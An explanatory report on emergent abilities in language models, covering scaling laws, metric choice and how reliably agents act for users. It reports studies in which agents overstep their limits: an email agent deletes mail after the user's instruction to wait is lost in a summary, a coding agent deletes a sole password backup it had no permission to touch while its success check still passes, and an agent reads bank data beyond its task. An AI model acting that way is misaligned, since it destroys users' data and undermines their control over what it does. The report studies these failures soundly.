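# Emergent and unexpected behaviour in language models, and how reliably agents built on them act for users

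## What is a language-model agent, and what does a user hand over to it?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a file system, so that it can act as well as write. People use agents to write code, look into questions, answer customers and organise calendars. How far they can rely on agents depends partly on emergent abilities, which larger models have, smaller models lack, and the smaller models' results did not predict. It also depends on delegation, in which a user gives an agent a task and lets the agent decide how to do it.

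### How a language model learns

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start out random and that no programmer sets them by hand. An automatic procedure called backpropagation adjusts them little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Trained models learn that apples grow on trees without anyone entering that fact.

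The same training recipe can produce somewhat different models because the starting parameters are random. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including those parameters. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance. They also use seeds to fix which tokens are randomly picked when a finished model runs.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works it out on the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and note the probability that it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for each token of the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

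loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of predicted tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 1.54. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is about 4.6, similar to that of an even choice among four or five tokens.

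Loss falls as developers use larger models, more text and more training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this decline. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models*, a blog post on the history of the subject, gives the version for model size that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020:

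L(N) = (Nc / N)^α

L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters, with the data held fixed. Nc and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained, and α sets how steeply the loss falls. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have 0.79 times the loss, and another tenfold increase would multiply the loss by 0.79 again. CSET notes that later work has replaced the exact curves, though the smooth decline has held up. The formula describes how well a model predicts text, and it doesn't directly predict performance on a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers, which changes less smoothly.

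### Later training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Later training turns the base model into something that people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by pretraining it and then running many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government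 (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of current agents' skill in planning and using tools to reinforcement learning and similar targeted training. Such training works best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to judge the answer.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a model can improve a great deal after pretraining. The company measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation organisation METR, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Yet OpenAI's models also improved a great deal during the slower period. Mowshowitz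 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but differ little in loss, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough, because the set of code is small and the two models may tokenise text differently, but it is enough reason not to infer a model's abilities from its loss.

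### Benchmarks and metrics

Researchers test abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A metric is the number that the rule produces. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 206 tasks in an invented office mailbox with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. Programs check some requirements, such as whether a folder exists, and a language model grades others against a written rubric. Scores range from 0 to 1, and when a task has both kinds of check, each kind counts for half of the score. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 0.5 and passes every check that the designers marked as critical. The best of the eight models tested, all since superseded, passed 69 of the 206 tasks (33.5%).

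Such a figure depends on the metric. Under a pass/fail metric, an agent that narrowly fails a task with a score of 0.45 counts the same as one that did nothing. A continuous metric, such as the average score, gives partial credit. EmailBench's bar for passing is also fairly low, since many pass/fail metrics count only fully correct answers.

### One request, step by step

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as an equation in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*: agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that adds tools and memory, but this report uses "harness" for both.

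Suppose a user asks an agent to sort an inbox and suggest what to delete. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this task on a mailbox of 460 emails, using gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI has published for anyone to run. Their request listed newsletters, promotions, automated notifications and anything obviously outdated as candidates for deletion, and included the words "don't act until I tell you to".

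The harness first assembles the text that the model will read, which consists of standing instructions for an email assistant, the user's message and descriptions of five tools for listing emails, reading one, deleting one, sending one and looking up a contact. The model continues this text as it would any other. If the continuation contains a tool call, a short piece of text in a set format that names a tool and its settings, the harness runs the matching function. The listing tool returns up to 25 emails, newest first, with their full contents. The harness adds them to the transcript and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then call a tool to list the next 25 emails or open a particular one, or it may write a list of suggestions for the user. This cycle of planning, acting and observing the result repeats until some rule stops it. In this experiment, the harness sent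 one reminder after a reply without a tool call and ended the session if the next reply had none either.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into deletions in the mailbox. A harness can include an approval gate, which holds an action until the user confirms it, but Wang and colleagues deliberately left one out so that the user's instruction to wait was the only safeguard.

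That instruction was part of the transcript, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens. Once the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, replacing it with a summary written by a model. The agent deleted no emails before that point in any session. Afterwards, the scripted user sent only messages such as "Continue.", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the instruction to wait. This rate comes from one model and an inbox that the researchers deliberately made too large, but compaction is an ordinary part of how agents handle long tasks.

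### What the user hands over

In the inbox request, the user hands over a task, access and discretion. Most of the request describes the task. The agent has more access than the task needs. It only has to read mail to suggest deletions, but it can also delete mail and send it in the user's name. The agent also has discretion over whatever the request leaves open, such as when a notice becomes outdated, whether a receipt counts as an automated notification, and whether to read each email to the end before judging it.

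Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this discretion as unavoidable because people delegate through short instructions that do not specify how to do the work. The agent interprets the request, chooses its actions and decides how to report them, and at each stage it can depart from what the user expected. The reporting stage is easy to overlook, but a user who reads only the agent's report has no other evidence of what it did.

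*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives a fuller definition of delegation, which includes transferring responsibility and accountability as well as authority, along with clear roles and boundaries and some way to establish trust. A one-sentence request to an agent transfers authority but little else on that list. Accountability is especially hard to transfer to software. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and hold that an identifiable party should answer for each agent.

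The boundary that matters most to the user is the authorised scope, which is the set of actions the instruction permits, whatever the agent is technically able to do. An action outside it is overreach, whether or not it does damage. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. Some of the 7 were things nobody had asked the agent to do, such as telephoning the airport. Others were uses of data, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, which was overreach even though it might well have improved the budget.

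### Capability, reliability and scope

Users who ask whether an agent "works" may mean several things. One is capability, or whether the agent can do the task. Most benchmarks measure this as an average success rate, but success must be defined carefully, because a tool call can run without error and still fetch the wrong message. In EmailBench, 99.7% of the tool calls by the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran without an observed failure, but the model passed only a third of the tasks.

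An agent that completes a task once may not complete it every time. Suppose two inbox agents each succeed in 80% of cases. One fails on every message in a foreign language and handles the rest without error, while the other fails at random on one message in five. The user of the first agent can avoid its failures by withholding messages in foreign languages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reliability as independent of raw capability. Reliability covers consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limits on the harm that failures cause. A weaker system can be highly reliable within its limits. EmailBench cannot settle how reliable its eight models are, because Singh and colleagues ran each of them once.

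An agent may also do more than the task it was given. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In one run, the agent Claude Code deleted all five. The automatic check for success still registered a pass because the rubbish was gone. The agent lacked permission to delete the other files. Nothing in the failure points to a lack of skill, and consistency would not prevent it, since an agent could wipe the folder on every run. Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it from context.

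Reliability and scope overlap. Rabanser and colleagues count violations of constraints under safety, one of their four dimensions of reliability, but they leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) separates them more sharply, with a benchmark that judges each run once for completing the task and again for staying within the user's authorisation. A single action from a list of forbidden ones fails the second test. Both judgements are necessary because an agent that did nothing would pass the second.

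### Why emergence matters to someone who delegates

Developers design a model's structure and training procedure, but the finished model's abilities are, in a phrase that CSET quotes, "discovered, not designed". Delegation depends on these abilities. No programmer wrote a rule for recognising an outdated newsletter, and a user who had to write one would save little time by using an agent. Training also shapes what a model does when the request gives no guidance, such as whether it asks before deleting something. Developers try to influence this behaviour in later training, and a harness can block some actions, but neither can cover every situation in a user's inbox. A user who hands over discretion therefore takes on the risk of behaviour that nobody specified, along with the useful abilities.

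## What counts as an emergent ability?

Researchers often call abilities that nobody programmed into a language model emergent, but their definitions of the word differ. Three behaviours of GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and has since replaced, show where they differ. The first is adding three-digit numbers. The second is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model continues with the French for that word, although its parameters have not changed. The third is repeating falsehoods that people believe, which nobody wanted the models to do.

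### Absent in small models, present in large ones

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They adapted this from the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who used "emergence" for changes in kind that result from increases in scale. Steinhardt drew on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

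Anderson's idea was that a large collection of parts can have properties that the parts lack. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) gives the examples of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not, and water, which is wet although a single water molecule is not. McKenzie defines emergence by this novelty. Suddenness and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compare two wholes, a large model and a small one.

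GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit Wei and colleagues' definition well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition and subtraction appear at 13 billion parameters, because they look for the point where a model does clearly better than chance. A random guess at a sum is almost never right, so 8% is enough. A model with that score is still too unreliable to use for arithmetic, so an ability can be present under this definition without being dependable.

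"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses a benchmark called Word in Context to show how a forecast can go wrong. The benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 reached about 55% on one set of questions, but that small lead disappeared on the official test set. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, yet its score rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

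Later writers separate the claim that small models lack an ability from the claim that extending their trend would not have predicted the large models' results. The first is visible in the scores, but the second depends partly on how the trend is drawn. The one-sentence definition includes only the first. CSET observes that, taken literally, it would also cover gradual improvement, such as that of professional basketball players, who slowly acquired abilities they lacked at the age of five. Wei and colleagues state elsewhere in their paper that extrapolation fails, and the 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* includes the word "suddenly" in its definition. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) divided the idea into sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that the choice of metric can produce both.

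Whether an ability counts as absent also depends on which models are compared. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's earlier LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting up numbers may explain this. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions at first helped only at about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon achieved a similar effect with 11 billion. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines developers who train only models large enough to acquire every ability easily. They would never see a model without a given ability, so they could not call any ability emergent, even though the models would be the same. Havlík also quotes a revised definition from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues that uses loss instead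 of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This accounts for small models that predict text unusually well, but it still requires weaker models for comparison.

In-context learning fits Wei and colleagues' definition, but they mostly assume models have it. They test many abilities with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt and helps only if the model can learn from them.

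On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, GPT-3 models became more likely to repeat human falsehoods as they got larger. This fits the definition of emergence poorly because it looks like a trend and not a jump, and Wei and colleagues discuss it among risks that deserve attention whether or not they are emergent. On a multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance, while the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance, so truthfulness was an emergent ability in that family of models.

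### A simpler description of what the system does

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, hold that a system has emergent properties when a simpler, higher-level description of it becomes possible and still predicts what it will do. A physicist could follow the position and momentum of every molecule in a liquid, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. This step, which they call coarse-graining, replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones, after which the details no longer matter for the prediction. They read Anderson's "different" as referring to these new variables and the rules that connect them. In their view, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

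One account of emergence lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold in any case of emergence. A new organisation may arise as the number of parts grows, or it may arise abruptly, as in a phase transition. The system may use compressed representations internally, or encode regularities using new basic elements. What it learned on one task may also help it with others.

Trained networks are a difficult case under this approach. Molecules in a liquid are alike and follow simple rules, so complex behaviour has to come from their interaction. Training adjusts each parameter of a network separately to fit an enormous body of human text, so complex behaviour may reflect the complexity of that text. Krakauer and colleagues call the physical case "knowledge-out" and the trained case "knowledge-in". They accept that emergence occurs in knowledge-in systems, such as flocks of birds, but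 only where researchers can connect a local mechanism to the overall pattern. A benchmark score measures only the overall pattern, so it is not enough to establish emergence by this standard.

To count addition as emergent, then, researchers would have to look inside the network. Addition would qualify if they found that GPT-3 adds column by column and carries the tens, and if they could predict its answers, including its mistakes, from this procedure without consulting its 175 billion parameters. A huge store of memorised sums and shortcuts would not qualify, even if it produced the same score. Krakauer and colleagues also explain how a jump in performance could happen without emergence. A computer program may fail until someone adds the last missing piece and then work at once, and training may in effect have programmed the network to add.

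In-context learning is a stronger candidate because models use this one capacity for many tasks, and researchers have traced part of it to particular circuits. The falsehoods are harder to classify. The description "the model repeats what people often write" is short and predicts the behaviour fairly well, but it describes the training text at least as much as the network.

The approach also includes cases that comparing models of different sizes would miss. Researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as possible emergence, but note that another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They consider the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete.

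This standard is demanding, and developers who need to know what their next model will be able to do can't wait for someone to meet it. But it is relevant to reliability, because a network that has learned to carry tens should be able to add numbers it has never seen, while one that relies on memorised sums may fail.

### Everything a network learns

CSET also describes a much broader sense, in which every ability and internal property that a network acquires is emergent, because developers design only its structure and training procedure. Engineers can explain a car from its parts and replace a part that fails. In most of computer science, they aim for the same modularity and associate emergence with bugs, but deep learning relies on emergence.

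*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) likewise calls behaviour emergent if it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". It describes the history of AI as one of developers gradually leaving more to training. Early machine-learning systems learned from examples how to perform a task, but experts still chose which features of the data the systems would use. Deep networks learned those features too. In models such as GPT-3, training also produced whole functions, such as in-context learning.

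Havlík defends the broad sense with the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the workings of a system's parts but nobody can derive it except by simulating the system. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, yet Havlík thinks training a network may be the only way to find out which abilities it will acquire. To show that small causes can have large effects, Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 0.0000000001 altered the result as much as drawing all of them afresh.

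This definition covers addition, in-context learning and the repetition of falsehoods, but also unsurprising abilities such as knowing that apples grow on trees. It therefore cannot identify which abilities will surprise developers. Its advantage is that it treats useful and harmful behaviour alike. The same training procedure produced GPT-3's arithmetic and its falsehoods, and nobody wrote a separate component for either.

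CSET and Krakauer and colleagues agree that training sets every parameter, but they disagree about whether this makes the result designed. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call an ability emergent if extensive training has programmed it. But pretraining trains a model to predict the next token, and addition helps with that only in the small part of the text that contains sums. It seems fair to say that a base model was designed to predict text and that its ability to add is a by-product. This is harder to argue for a model whose developers later used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, because correct answers were then the target.

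### Abilities that nobody trained for

Many writers call an ability "emergent" if a model gains it without being explicitly trained for it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), for example, notes that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers without such training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, object that this may mean either that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, or that the data contained such material and the developers were unaware of it.

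To show that a model's training data contained nothing relevant to an ability, researchers would have to search all of it, and companies often keep it secret. Even when the data are public, Rogers and Luccioni know of no method for determining how much evidence, and of which kinds, contributed to a given output. New test questions do not solve the problem, because they may closely resemble old ones. If "emergent" means only that the developers were unaware of relevant training data, the word describes their knowledge of the web. Rogers and Luccioni point out that ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, which is unsurprising because so many records of chess games are online.

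All three of the GPT-3 cases probably have some basis in the training data. Web text contains sums and the falsehoods themselves. Experiments by Stephanie Chan and colleagues, which Rogers and Luccioni cite, suggest that in-context learning develops only when the training sequences are structured similarly to the test. But OpenAI did not make any of the three a goal of GPT-3's training.

### Does in-context learning explain the rest?

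Sheng Lu and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) that most of the listed abilities are a single ability. They studied 18 models and concluded that the supposed emergent abilities result from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge" (quoted in Havlík).

Much of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from few-shot prompting, which gives the model examples of the task. Lu and colleagues argue that a good score then shows that the model can learn a task from examples, and that it may not have had a separate ability for that task beforehand. Models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, often succeed without any examples. Lu and colleagues attribute this to implicit in-context learning, meaning that the tuning lets the model use an instruction much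 as it would use examples. If they are right, many of the surprising abilities come from one general skill that, as Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, improves predictably with size. There would then be less reason to expect larger models to acquire unrelated abilities without warning.

In-context learning itself still needs explaining. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a property of GPT-3 that OpenAI did not specifically train for or anticipate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) counts it as emergent in its own right, because new structures in the network combine with more general abilities and improve several tasks at once. On that view, Lu and colleagues have reduced the number of emergent abilities, but in-context learning is still one of them.

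The argument also does not explain why tasks with similar prompts need models of such different sizes. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 managed three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion, and Word in Context, a test of word meanings, required PaLM's 540 billion. Each task must require something besides the ability to learn from a prompt. For questions about word meanings, that could be memory and knowledge of language, but this explanation is less convincing for longer sums. Memory would simply explain the falsehoods, which the models could have absorbed from their training text.

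Havlík makes the more basic objection that nobody can credit an ability to the prompt instead of the model. A network does nothing without an input, and at the level of its neurons an example, an instruction and a question are all just patterns of activity. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "not truly emergent", but it does not undermine the experimental approach. Researchers can keep a model fixed, change its prompt and measure the difference to learn under what conditions the ability appears. Agents usually meet those conditions because the harness gives the model instructions and often examples, so an ability that depends on the prompt is no less real for their users.

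### Sudden, untrained-for and unforeseen

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks separately whether an ability is sudden, untrained-for or unforeseen. It is sudden if scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise steeply over a narrow range of sizes. It is untrained-for if the developers did not make it a goal of training, regardless of what the training text contained. It is unforeseen if the people concerned did not predict it.

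| | Sudden? | Untrained-for? | Unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes, if only fully correct sums count | Yes, though the web contains sums | Yes, if the forecast extends the small models' scores |
| In-context learning in GPT-3 | Unclear from a comparison with GPT-2 alone | Yes, though text contains repeated patterns | Yes, according to Bommasani and colleagues |
| Repeating falsehoods | No, it increased with size | Yes, though the falsehoods were in the text | Partly: larger models usually do better, but imitation of human text makes it understandable |

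Whether an ability appears suddenly, whether anyone predicted it, and whether developers trained for it are separate questions. Someone may correctly predict a sudden jump, while a gradual improvement may go unnoticed because nobody thought to test for it. An ability that developers didn't train for in one model may be a direct goal of training in the next. If extrapolating from smaller models would have missed an ability, it is unforeseen in that specific sense, whether or not developers trained for it.

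The dispute over scoring is about suddenness, and so is much of the research into what changes inside a network when an ability appears. Forecasting is about unforeseen abilities. When an agent does something nobody requested, it matters whether its developers trained for that behaviour and whether they or the user foresaw it. Whether an agent stays within its authorised scope also depends partly on what its user could foresee. None of the three senses bears on consistency, performance on long tasks or the quality of unsupervised work, because an agent may be reliable or unreliable however it acquired its abilities. The question of whether emergent abilities make agents more reliable concerns abilities that the smaller models' results did not predict.

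## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look that way?

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumped at its largest size, although loss falls smoothly as models grow. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps can appear without any sudden change in the models, because a pass/fail metric can make steady improvement look abrupt and a small test can hide earlier progress. Their argument explains some of the reported jumps, but not others found in later experiments.

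### How steady improvement can look like a jump

An exact-match metric gives an answer one point if every token is right and no points otherwise. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If success on one token does not depend on success on the others, then

exact-match score ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

The probability p follows from the loss. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is 0.105, it gives the correct token a probability of e^(−0.105), or about 0.90. Since loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly towards 1. For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

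| p | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected, L(1 − p) | Exact-match score, p^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, p rises by less than a quarter, but the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The expected number of wrong tokens, which gives partial credit, falls in proportion to the error rate. For a one-token answer, the exact-match score equals p, and the two metrics diverge more as answers get longer.

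GPT-3's addition scores jumped as the models grew, but by a rough estimate its accuracy on single digits did not improve any faster. If the answer consists of three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Single-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the 6-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and by about 13 points per doubling from there to 175 billion.

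Multiple-choice scoring can also make a small change in a model look large. The model usually earns a point on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits, so errors cluster. In the extreme case, a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, and a p of 0.80 then gives an exact-match score of 0.80, not the 0.11 given by the formula. The formula can therefore exaggerate how steeply the score rises. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the assumption because the resulting curves resembled the published ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: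 A Survey*, object that this resemblance was judged by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

### How a small test hides a small ability

A test of 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate much below 1%. If a model has a 0.5 chance of getting each token right and answers are ten tokens long, it will get about one answer in a thousand exactly right. It would score zero on about nine in ten such tests, and readers would conclude that it lacked the ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

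Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates without writing more questions. They had the model answer the same question up to about 100,000 times, until one or two answers passed, and then divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. In models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, improved steadily with size. One task was naming a film from a string of emoji, which researchers had cited as an emergent ability. The method is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and hides such small differences.

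A gradual improvement can also look sudden when the models tested are far apart in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score stayed low and then rose sharply at the largest model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved gradually with model size. They also generated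 more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced. They note that some of the new curves are still irregular, and that the graph of accuracy on the larger test uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic skill. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This objection is fair, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that the outputs contained signs of progress that exact match did not measure.

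The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks published in 2022. Its creators defined two numbers that describe how scores change across a series of models ordered by size:

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between the scores of neighbouring models. R is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst. One huge step barely affects the median but greatly increases the mean, so a sudden jump gives high breakthroughness and low linearity. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points and R is 85, so breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5, and linearity is about 2.1. An even climb from 5% to 90% would give 3 on both. *Random Scaling of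 Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses both numbers to show that models trained from different seeds can produce either a sudden jump or a steady climb.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness for every combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Because high breakthroughness only suggests a jump, they also checked a list that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had compiled by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps were under exact match or multiple-choice grading.

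According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counted a jump only if breakthroughness exceeded 100. They consider this too strict and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also qualify, although their own example would fall below 20. A value above 100 usually requires almost flat scores before the jump. For instance, scores of 1%, 1.5%, 1%, 1.5% and then 90% give 178. Counting metrics is also a problem, because several of the 39 are specialised measures, such as scores for gender bias, on which nobody would expect an ability to appear. Exact match and multiple-choice grading are the usual ways to score an answer, so they would account for many of the reported jumps even if some jumps were real.

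Schaeffer and colleagues also re-scored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had appeared to jump, replacing multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that always puts its full confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. Du and colleagues calculated what such even guessing would score on four of the LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model had done better.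 That conclusion is uncertain because they had to guess how the published scores were scaled, but part of a smooth improvement in Brier score can come from models spreading their probabilities more evenly when they guess.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of emergence. One kind of network compressed and rebuilt photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with networks that recognised handwritten characters or digits when they gave credit only for getting every item right in a sequence of up to five. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language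 models.

Claims in the press went further than the paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming. The published paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that some previously reported ones appear to be mirages.

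### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The explanation assumes that p rises smoothly, but for some tasks it does not. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei points to a BIG-Bench task in which models write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Loss on the correct answer also bends sharply at a certain model size, which would have been hard to predict from the smaller models. On a modified arithmetic task, Wei found that loss was only slightly smoother than accuracy.

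Another common example is translation from French to English, where scores jump under BLEU, a metric that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU also changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly, even though it gives partial credit. The standard version counts matching sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. The researchers note that even a perfect three-word sentence gets a zero. A jump in BLEU is therefore much weaker evidence of a sudden change in ability than a bend in the loss would be.

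Some continuous metrics can miss a jump because they measure something other than the ability. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked the perplexity of correct and incorrect options on multiple-choice tasks during training. On six tasks with sudden gains, accuracy rose steeply once the models' general perplexity dropped below 8. At about the same point, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen in models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. Du and colleagues point out that a model can assign steadily more probability to the correct option while also assigning more to the wrong ones. Its perplexity on correct options then improves smoothly, although it is no better at telling them from the wrong ones.

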